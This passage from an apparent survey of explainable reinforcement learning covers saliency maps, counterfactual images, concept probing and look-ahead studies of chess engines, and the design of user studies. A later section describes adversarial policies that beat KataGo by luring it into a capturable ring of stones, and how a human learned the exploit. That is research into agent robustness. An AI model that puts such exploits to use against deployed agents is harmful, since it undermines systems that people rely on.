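2. It computes shares again for the other moves only, and measures how much these change with a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the KL divergence D. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D), so K is 1 if the other moves keep the same shares and approaches 0 if they change a lot.
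3. The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either of them is low.

The table applies this to an invented position with three legal moves. It also shows the simpler measure, the fall in the chosen move's value.

| Piece removed | Chosen move | Second move | Third move | Fall in chosen move's value | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
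| Own queen | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Protecting knight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Enemy pawn | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 |

SARFA correctly ignores the queen, which the simpler measure marks almost as brightly as the knight. But it still scores the pawn fairly high, although the pawn should hardly count. K can't fall below 0.59 with only two other moves of equal value, but it could fall to 0.23 with thirty, so the correction can be stronger in a real chess position. The scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. If an agent has thirty moves to choose from and their values all lie between −1 and 1, the shares will be small and close together, and the analyst may have to rescale the values to get a readable map.

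The method has other limits, which Puri and colleagues acknowledge. It can't mark an empty square, although an open line is often the reason a chess move works. It also tests pieces one at a time, so if two knights protect the same square, removing either one may change nothing, and the map will mark neither.

### Solving puzzles with a map

Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

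| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, but much worse with the other two kinds. The paper's text contradicts its table on one of these results, describing the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than none. If the table is right, people rely on highlighted pieces so heavily that a poor map makes them perform much worse.

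A map of the correct move is also a hint, since it marks the pieces involved in the solution before the player has found it. The study therefore shows that a good map can help people find a strong move, but it doesn't test whether they understand the agent that chose it. That agent, Stockfish 10, searches ahead and evaluates positions with a hand-written formula rather than one learned from rewards. The paper also includes maps for learned agents that play Go and Atari games, but doesn't study people using them.

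### What happens to the map when the game changes

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain learned agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment to check it.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and hits many bricks. In one scene, the map was bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. They used a version of the game whose state they could edit, and shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less bright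 when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

Despite this result, the agent may have learned to aim at tunnels, but only where it usually digs them. An observer who watches it play normally might never notice this restriction. The explanation "it aims at tunnels" would then lead the observer to predict the wrong behaviour whenever a tunnel appeared somewhere else.

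The other tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the agent's own figure, so the agent might have been using the score to track its position on a familiar route. When the researchers changed the displayed score, the agent collected less reward, typically because it died earlier, which showed that the score affected its play. But the score's brightness over time barely changed, even though some alterations reduced the reward much more than others, so an analyst could not have judged from the map alone how much the score mattered.

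Moving enemies closer to the agent or further away had almost no effect on their brightness. Measurements over 1,000 frames also didn't support the impression that enemies were brighter when near the agent, as they would be if it was watching out for them.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which then need testing. They recommend stating, for each claim, what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should follow. They also point out that the game could not produce a blurred patch, so the network may react to one in ways that reveal little about normal play. Removing a chess piece is less artificial, because it usually leaves a position that could occur in a game.

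One of Puri and colleagues' tests addresses part of this criticism. Strong players had marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps agreed with them at 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each puzzle, the agreement stayed at 0.92, so SARFA's maps are stable when something irrelevant changes. The Breakout test was harder because the map had to follow an important feature to a new place.

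### Pictures of a state in which the agent would act differently

A counterfactual image shows a state in which the agent would choose a different action, but which is otherwise as close as possible to the actual state. Observers compare it with the actual image to see what made the difference. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. A neural network that generates images gradually alters the game screen until the agent's action changes. In Space Invaders, it can show what would have to be different for the agent to shoot. The researchers imagined people watching a replay and asking for such images at key moments, and they tested the images on 30 people who were not experts in machine learning.

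The later paper, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), reports two user studies. The first found that the images were faithful enough to the real game. In the second, the images helped participants identify a flawed agent and work out what was wrong with it, even though some contained visible errors. The researchers found that people also needed the changes highlighted and a summary table. The benefit therefore came from the whole display, and the images alone might help less.

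Finding a fault is easier than describing how a competent agent plays. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber and colleagues generated images for three Pac-Man agents, called the blue-ghost, power-pill and fear-ghosts agents. They used the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV program to choose the states for their user study, and the paper shows the new images alongside ones made with Olson and colleagues' method. It also covers a normal and a flawed Space Invaders agent, with images that show when each agent would do the opposite of what it did.

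An image generator can change several things at once, though perhaps only one of them affected the agent. An analyst can find out which by undoing the changes one at a time and running the agent on each version. The altered state must also be allowed by the rules, as with edited positions.

There is a further problem with agents that randomise, such as Row, which plays A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. After Row has played A, the nearest state in which it might have played B is the same state. A useful image for such an agent would show a state in which the probability of A is very different.

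### Reading a known idea from the activations

Saliency maps and counterfactual images refer to pieces and pixels, but players explain chess in terms of ideas such as king safety. Concept probing tests whether such an idea is present in the network. It works in four steps:

1. The analyst needs a formula that gives the idea a number in any position. Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, contains formulas for king safety, threats and many other ideas.
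2. A program runs the network on thousands of positions and records the activations of one layer.
3. It fits a probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the formula's number. The network itself doesn't change.
4. It tests the probe on positions that it did not use for fitting.

The probe has to be simple. A powerful one could itself compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, so its success would not show whether the network had computed it.

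McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used this method on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing itself. They took the ideas in Stockfish 8 and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. For most ideas, they fitted each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. They repeated this for every layer and for networks saved at different points in training.

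For many ideas, probes on the trained network did much better than probes on the raw input or the untrained network, which did poorly. Accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, it usually increased up to about the tenth of 20 layers and then levelled off. AlphaZero had therefore computed much of what these human ideas describe without anyone teaching them to it.

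A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one, because a probe tests only for the concept as the formula defines it. For example, the match between AlphaZero's internal representations and Stockfish's measure of threats improved during training but later declined as AlphaZero became stronger. AlphaZero may have stopped representing threats so clearly, or it may have developed a better measure of them than Stockfish's.

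The researchers also examined 12 of the probe's mistakes, in which it scored White's position far higher than Stockfish's formula did. In all of them, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's activations may already have reflected the coming capture, whereas the formula counted the pieces still on the board.

McGrath and colleagues note that concept methods of this type show only correlation. If a probe can predict king safety from a layer's activations, an analyst can conclude that the layer contains that information, but not that the network used it to choose a particular rook move.

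### Does the network look ahead?

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a network also uses what it represents. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero that normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations. They removed the search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. The network alone was still rated above 2600 on the website Lichess.

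In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the third move. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent something about the rook on h4 while choosing the knight move. Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

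Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which allows a technique called activation patching. Researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the winning move was less attractive. They then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much less likely the winning move became.

Copying the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the winning move (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability) by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

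The network also has components called attention heads, which carry information between squares. In the twelfth layer, one head often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting this connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could identify the third move's destination 92% of the time in the trained network, compared with 15% in an untrained one.

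The probe shows that the network contains information about the third move, and the other two experiments show that the network uses this information to choose the first move. But the puzzles were unusually difficult, and Leela had solved all of them, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the network's activations for the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if the network compares the two. In longer puzzles, Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and weak traces of the seventh.

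Cruz says these experiments can't determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. Many explanations don't depend on the answer. A commentator can say that the knight move depended on the rook being able to reach h4, provided the experiment works in that position. Saying that the network considered the checkmate and then decided on the knight move would require more evidence.

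### Finding the winning move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela's network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. They applied the network's final step, which turns activations into move probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. The result is the move the network would play if the remaining layers added nothing. Leaving out only the last layer reduced the network's playing strength from 2268 to 1670 Elo in their tournament.

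In some puzzles, however, a middle layer had the right answer but the complete network did not. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. Nearly half end in checkmate. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Leela has a separate output that estimates the result of the game, and in 97% of the puzzles this estimate was better after the winning move than after the move the network chose.

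The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on them, the results were similar but somewhat weaker. In one puzzle, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the connection between the third and first moves reduced this to 1.0%. The network was therefore using information about the third move, but other influences on its choice were stronger.

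The researchers suspected a preference for safe play, so they measured how much each layer's favoured moves improved Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and threats. The later layers favoured more cautious moves. The researchers then altered the activations in layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Altering the activations in random directions helped much less.

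The alteration also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover solutions that earlier layers had found. Puzzle solutions usually involve sacrifices and attacks, and a network pushed towards aggressive play will find more of these moves even if caution was not the original problem. Testing the same change in ordinary positions where a quiet move is best would show how much of the gain comes from this general push towards aggression. Sandmann and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say they don't know exactly how the network implements its caution.

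The researchers also checked whether training had rewarded the wrong move. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its own search. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of it went to the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught the network the right answer. With enough search, the full engine plays that move. An analyst explaining a move therefore has to know whether the network chose it alone or with search, because the look-ahead inside the network may point to a different move.

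### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probing can find only ideas for which someone already has a formula. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people don't have. They began with AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations. For a given position, they took the line AlphaZero preferred and some lines it rejected, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then looked for a set of weights v, with as many of them as possible equal to zero, such that

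v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ are the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ those in a rejected one. The weighted sum measures something that the preferred line has more of. It might correspond to a known idea, such as active pieces, or to one without a name. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids.

The researchers kept only ideas that passed two tests. To check that an idea could be taught, they trained another AI agent on example positions and measured whether it improved faster at playing them. To check that the idea was new, they compared the activations produced by AlphaZero's games with those produced by human games and looked for patterns that appeared only in the former.

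In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to regroup, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

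They therefore taught the ideas through examples. Four grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated an idea. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and tried again. All four improved at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested they understood its plans. The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), says the results "show" an improvement, while the published version says they "suggest" one.

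The more cautious wording seems right. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved about one time in 16. The study compared them with their own earlier results and had no control group of players who studied something else. The grandmasters might have improved because they had practised, or because they had learned that AlphaZero's answer is often the one that looks wrong. A grandmaster who knows this can reject the obvious capture without having learned the idea behind the queen move.

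A second group could study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then take the same test. If the first group improved more, the particular examples must have helped. The researchers made a similar comparison when they selected the ideas, checking that examples chosen with random weights did not help the AI agent.

The study also doesn't establish that AlphaZero chose its moves because of these ideas. The method finds ideas that are more common in the lines AlphaZero prefers, but they could be a side effect of whatever determines its choice. One could test this by changing the activations in the direction of v and checking whether the network's preferred move changes. Grandmasters can still benefit from an idea that fails this test, but a commentator shouldn't give it as the reason for the move.

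### Turning concepts into commentary

Most spectators need explanations in words, though examples may be enough for a grandmaster. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes a two-stage method for writing chess commentary. A program first fits a simple classifier to the activations of a Leela network for each idea on a list from Stockfish 8. For any position, each classifier then scores how strongly its idea applies. The program selects the ideas that best fit the position and the move, and passes them to a language model, which writes the commentary.

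This gives the language model information about the position from a much stronger chess player. But the list contains only ideas that Stockfish's programmers had written down, so it could at best describe AlphaZero's plan for the queen on c1 as one of those ideas.

The paper also proposes a method for judging the commentary, which it treats as a separate problem. This is difficult because one sentence can make several claims that each need a different check. For example, the commentary might read, "White moves the rook to e1, which makes the king safer, and this is why the engine preferred it to the capture."

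| Part of the sentence | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The rook moves to e1 | Compare it with the record of the game |
| The king is safer | Ask strong players, or compute king safety before and after the move |
| The engine preferred the move for this reason | Change king safety inside the network and see whether it still prefers the rook move |

A strong player or another language model can judge the first two parts from the board, but judging the third requires experiments on the network. If the network still prefers the rook move after researchers change its activations for king safety, the commentary should say only that the move also makes the king safer.

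## Testing whether observers understand the agent

An explanation can be true to the network and still teach observers nothing, so researchers also have to test it on people. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) points out that each of the several measures they have used assumes its own definition of understanding. Rating surveys assume that people understand an agent if enough of them feel they do, while prediction tests assume that understanding an agent means being able to predict it.

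### What each measure can show

| Observer's task | What a good result shows | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Knowledge of how the agent acts in positions like those tested | One action is much more common than the rest |
| Name the agent's goal | Ability to tell apart the goals on offer | A single clue that rules out the other goals |
| Choose the stronger of two agents | A sense of how well each one plays | Clips that happen to show one agent's best moments |
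| Find a fault | Knowledge of where the agent goes wrong | A fault so obvious that nobody needs an explanation |
| Play better against it | Knowledge the observer can use | Practice at the game |
| Rate one's own understanding or trust | How the explanation feels to its readers | Fluent writing or an attractive display |

In most studies, participants predict the agent's next action. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so explanations of single actions may not reveal the larger reasoning. Explanations that mention the next action also can't be tested this way, because they would give away the answer. As an intermediate question, they suggest asking what the agent is trying to achieve over its next handful of actions.

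Prediction tests can also measure the wrong thing when the explanation is a surrogate model. In the study designed in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), participants use a simplified policy, such as a decision tree, to work out which action the agent would take. The simplified policy may choose a different action from the agent, so a participant can read it correctly and still predict the agent's action incorrectly.

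Asking observers to name an agent's goal works well if researchers have trained several agents with different rewards, because the researchers then know the right answer. It is less useful for an agent whose only goal is to win, like the one in Generals.io. Observers need even less knowledge of how the agents play to choose the stronger of two, since they can look for blunders.

To test whether observers can find an agent's faults, researchers often plant a fault themselves. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a faulty driving agent made from two others. One drives normally until a trigger event, such as being in the second lane and below another car. Then the other takes over and tries to hit other cars. In Olson and colleagues' Space Invaders study, the flawed agent could not see its own ship. Rachum and colleagues report that counterfactual images raised the share of participants who identified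 this flaw from 57% to 90%.

Researchers have no list of correct answers for faults they didn't plant. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) describes one solution, in which participants reported any abnormal behaviour they noticed, planted or not, and reviewers judged whether it really was abnormal. Participants also took the place of one agent in a team, and the researchers recorded how often the team won. Win rates show whether people can use what they have learned, but they also depend on how well people play. People who compete against an agent also improve with practice, so this measure needs a control group, which the grandmaster study lacked.

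Another problem with trust ratings is that more trust is better only if the agent deserves it. An explanation that makes observers trust an agent that is about to lose has made their understanding worse.

Rachum and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which an explanation must help someone repair a broken agent. Researchers would plant a fault, such as a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, and give the agent and one explanation method to an AI coding assistant. They would then measure how well the repaired agent performs. For comparison, one assistant would get no explanation method and another a description of the fault. The paper presents only the design, and results from an AI assistant may not apply to people. The test would suit developers better than spectators, who can't change the agent.

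### Guessing the goals of four Ms. Pac-Man agents

The most direct comparison of explanation methods, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), asked people to name an agent's goal. The study trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue |
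| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They recruited 100 people online from North America and the UK. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. A question showed a situation in the game and an explanation of one agent's behaviour there. Participants chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The methods were:

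- **Similar video:** a recording of what the agent did after a similar situation during training.
- **Reward forecast:** a description and chart of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps.
- **Action description:** a statement of the agent's next action.
- **Saliency map:** an image made with SARFA, the method that helped chess players solve puzzles.

The table shows the published results and the scores that guessing would produce. The fourth column covers answers given at the top two confidence levels.

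| Method | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct | Correct when confident | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 53.0% | 44 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Action description | 28.7% | 8 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 24% | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | 5 | 25% | |

Only the videos produced results clearly above chance for every goal, ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. With the reward forecasts, participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time but did little better than chance on the others. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so they could identify it from a minus sign.

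Participants who saw the action descriptions identified the surviving agent's goal 46.5% of the time. However, they also chose "survive" about a third of the time for the other agents, so part of this score reflects a preference for that answer. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. This is compatible with SARFA's success in chess, where the maps helped people find one good move. People may learn little about an agent's goal over a whole game from seeing which parts of the screen affected an action.

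The success of the videos is hard to interpret because observers may have learned simply from watching the agent play. Towers and colleagues describe no group that watched ordinary replays without an explanation. Such a group might have done just as well, which would mean that the method's way of choosing clips added nothing.

### Confidence compared with accuracy

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those 859 were correct. Confidence was a useful signal with the videos, where 57% of confident answers and 38% of unconfident ones were correct. With the action descriptions, confident answers were correct less often than unconfident ones (28% versus 33%), and very confident answers were correct only 21% of the time.

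People's ratings of their own understanding were no better a guide to their accuracy. They felt they understood the action descriptions almost as well as the videos, although their answers with the descriptions were close to chance. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although these led to the second most accurate answers. People may have overestimated how much they learned about the agent's goal from the action descriptions because a short sentence about the next action is easy to understand.

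Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use ratings to judge whether an explanation works. They acknowledge that some participants found the instructions confusing, that the study didn't check whether people were still paying attention, and that the agents sometimes did poorly at their own goals. Four questions per method are also too few to tell much about any one person. About 68 people in 100 would get at least one of four right by guessing alone, and 67 did so with the saliency maps.

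### Reviewing an agent's decisions step by step

Observers may also get more from an explanation if they have a procedure for using it. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted after-action review, a method the US Army developed for discussing training exercises. In their version, a facilitator guides one or more observers through seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the game.
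2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. An observer says what did happen.
5. The observer suggests why it happened.
6. The observer states what they learned from this decision.
7. After the last decision, the observer sums up what they learned from all of them.

In Mai and colleagues' qualitative study, participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts. In a longer article, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues added a second study comparing types of explanation. When the explanation displayed the agent's predictions, participants could show that some of those predictions were false.

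In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) compared people who followed the steps with people who didn't. The 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a course in AI. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to the review group and 32 to the comparison group. Everyone watched the same agent lose a simplified StarCraft II game, in which two AI players buy buildings that produce troops. The agent chose its moves by predicting the next two rounds and estimating who would win.

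Both groups got the same explanation, a diagram of these predictions for five possible moves. The diagram contained ten faults. Five were impossible or inaccurate predictions of the next state, such as a building producing two new units when it can produce only one per round. The other five were wrong estimates of the result, including a 0.1% chance of the agent winning after a move almost identical to another move rated above 99%.

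The replay paused at two decisions, and people had 10 to 40 minutes for each. Everyone predicted the agent's move, watched it and described what had happened. The review group also wrote why they thought the agent made the move and what they would change. Everyone then searched the diagram and reported anything that looked like a problem. The review group answered the same three questions about every problem and could label it. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the comparison group could move freely.

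| Average per person | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. People who report more problems will usually find more faults, but a larger share of their reports should then be wrong. The review group found more faults, and a smaller share of their reports were wrong. The paper's claim that they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault comes from an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference; the share of faults they found was about three times as high.

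The review group spent significantly longer on both decisions, which may explain part of the improvement. The study also can't show which part of the procedure helped. People who labelled problems with concepts from the game or from AI tended to find more faults, but that may be because they understood the diagram better.

Even the review group missed more than three quarters of the faults, although Khanna and colleagues had exaggerated some of them after pilot participants struggled. The low share of correct reports is less worrying because the researchers told participants that anything they thought was a problem counted as one, so some "wrong" reports may have been reasonable criticisms of the agent's strategy.

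All the faults in this study were visible in the diagram, and participants could find many of them by counting units or comparing rows. The results show that a fixed procedure helps people check an agent's predictions, but not whether the same people could say how the agent would lose its next match.

Later software supports reviews of this kind. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool that shows videos from a person's and an agent's points of view side by side, with a timeline and a chat window for questions. The tool is for people and agents who work together, but in a contest the same layout could show what each player was able to see.

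### Weaknesses that a strong record can hide

A review can find only faults that appear in the matches reviewed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed how much a review can miss. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run that copy's network on any position.

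The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. People had used KataGo as a training partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

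Czarnecki and colleagues found that cycles shrink among the strongest players, but most of the agents they compared had not trained to beat a particular opponent, so their finding doesn't rule out such a case.

Observers can learn the weakness by studying the right matches. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the attacker's game records. He then used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He could exploit the weakness without knowing why the network misjudges rings of stones, which is still only partly understood.

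A good record against known attacks is also limited evidence that an agent will resist new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to resist an attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat it again. The final version reliably beat all the earlier attackers when it searched ahead. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of its games at one search setting, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. Two other defences also failed against new attackers.

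The card-game agent ByteRL is a less dramatic example. It beat one of China's top ten Hearthstone players and won a 2022 competition in a smaller game, Legends of Code and Magic, by a large margin. In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) trained an agent to imitate ByteRL in the smaller game and then to beat it. Cards in this game come from a pool that normally changes with every match. When the researchers limited the game to 32 pools, their agent won 90.4% of matches, but with 1,024 pools it won only 54.2%. ByteRL also chose the decks for both sides. These preliminary results show that ByteRL can be exploited in particular situations, but not how often it would lose the full game.

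### Why ordinary matches can make observers overconfident

Suppose a weakness appears in one ordinary match in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 matches then has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. If the sample contains none, any summary, rule or causal graph based on it will describe an agent without the weakness, and a test on other ordinary matches will probably confirm the description. But an opponent who knows about the weakness may be able to trigger it in almost every match.

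The agent's own value estimates can make the problem worse. In games that KataGo lost to the attacker, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. A live display would have reported this estimate correctly but misled spectators about who was winning. Adjusting the estimate to match results from ordinary games wouldn't have helped much, because such positions hardly ever occurred in them.

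Researchers can detect overconfidence by asking people how likely each of their answers is to be right. The table gives invented results for a test in which people predict what an agent will do.

| What people studied | Opponents in the test | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays only | Familiar | 60% | 61% |
| Replays only | Unfamiliar | 52% | 55% |
| Replays and explanations | Familiar | 75% | 76% |
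| Replays and explanations | Unfamiliar | 50% | 73% |

With familiar opponents, people who saw the explanations knew more than those who saw only replays, and their confidence matched their accuracy. With unfamiliar opponents, they did no better than the replay-only group and were far too confident, while the replay-only group had a better idea of how little they knew. Testing only familiar opponents would have made the explanations look like a clear success.

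### A test for a competitive agent

A test can reveal this pattern only if it uses matches that neither the participants nor the people writing the explanations have seen. The researchers should use one version of the agent throughout and set the test matches aside before anyone prepares an explanation. Half of those matches could be against familiar opponents and half against new ones. If the developers can run a copy of the agent, the new opponents should include one trained specifically to beat it.

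The researchers then randomly assign participants to two groups. One group watches replays for 30 minutes, while the other spends 30 minutes on both replays and explanations. Equal time matters because people learn from watching the agent, so an explanation that takes ten minutes to read should teach them more than ten more minutes of replays would. The tank experiment had a group that saw only the game and the score, but the study with eight strategy-game experts gave participants different tools in each of its two conditions.

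The no-explanation baseline is important because, in an earlier benchmark mentioned by Rachum and colleagues, no explanation method beat it. That benchmark used a language model to make the predictions.

During the test, both groups watch the unseen matches without explanations. The video pauses at chosen moments, and participants predict whether the agent will mainly attack, defend or expand over the next 20 turns and state how likely they are to be right. The 20-turn period avoids rewarding people for guessing trivial moves. If researchers define the three options in advance, they can determine the correct answer from the match record.

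A study should report the score observers could get without understanding the agent. With three options, random guessing gives 33% on average. But if the agent attacks in 60% of the test positions, someone who always answers "attack" will score 60%. Researchers can choose positions so that each answer is correct equally often, or report 60% as the baseline.

Researchers need a different scoring method for agents that randomise. For Row, which should play B 60% of the time, they can ask observers for the probability of B. The penalty is the squared difference between the observer's answer and the result, which counts as 1 for B and 0 for A. The average penalty is 0.24 for an answer of 60%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.40 for 100%. The correct answer gets the lowest penalty, but its margin over 50% is so small that the test needs many answers.

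Participants could also play against the agent before and after the study period. A few matches against a different agent at both times would help separate knowledge of this agent from general improvement at the game.

### How many answers the test needs

Ten questions with two possible answers each are too few to reliably distinguish observers who understand the agent from those who are guessing. If someone who understands the agent answers 70% of questions correctly, they will typically get seven right, but someone guessing will get at least seven right 17% of the time. With 50 questions, researchers could require 33 correct answers, a score that someone guessing would reach only 1.6% of the time and someone with 70% accuracy would reach about 78% of the time.

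Comparing two groups takes more answers because luck affects both scores. Suppose the replay group's true accuracy is 50% and the explanation group's is 70%. For a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting this one, a standard approximation for the number of answers per group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 90 answers in each group.

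The formula treats every answer as independent, but some people are better at the task than others, so answers from the same person tend to be alike. If each person answers ten questions and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 171 answers, or 18 people. The same 18 could answer ten more questions about unfamiliar opponents, so that researchers can test for a difference on those questions too.

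Smaller effects are much harder to detect. To tell 50% from 60%, each group would need about 384 independent answers, or 73 people answering ten questions each with the same correlation. The questions should also come from many different matches. If all ten come from one match, adding people will show more precisely how well they understand that match, but not whether they understand the agent.
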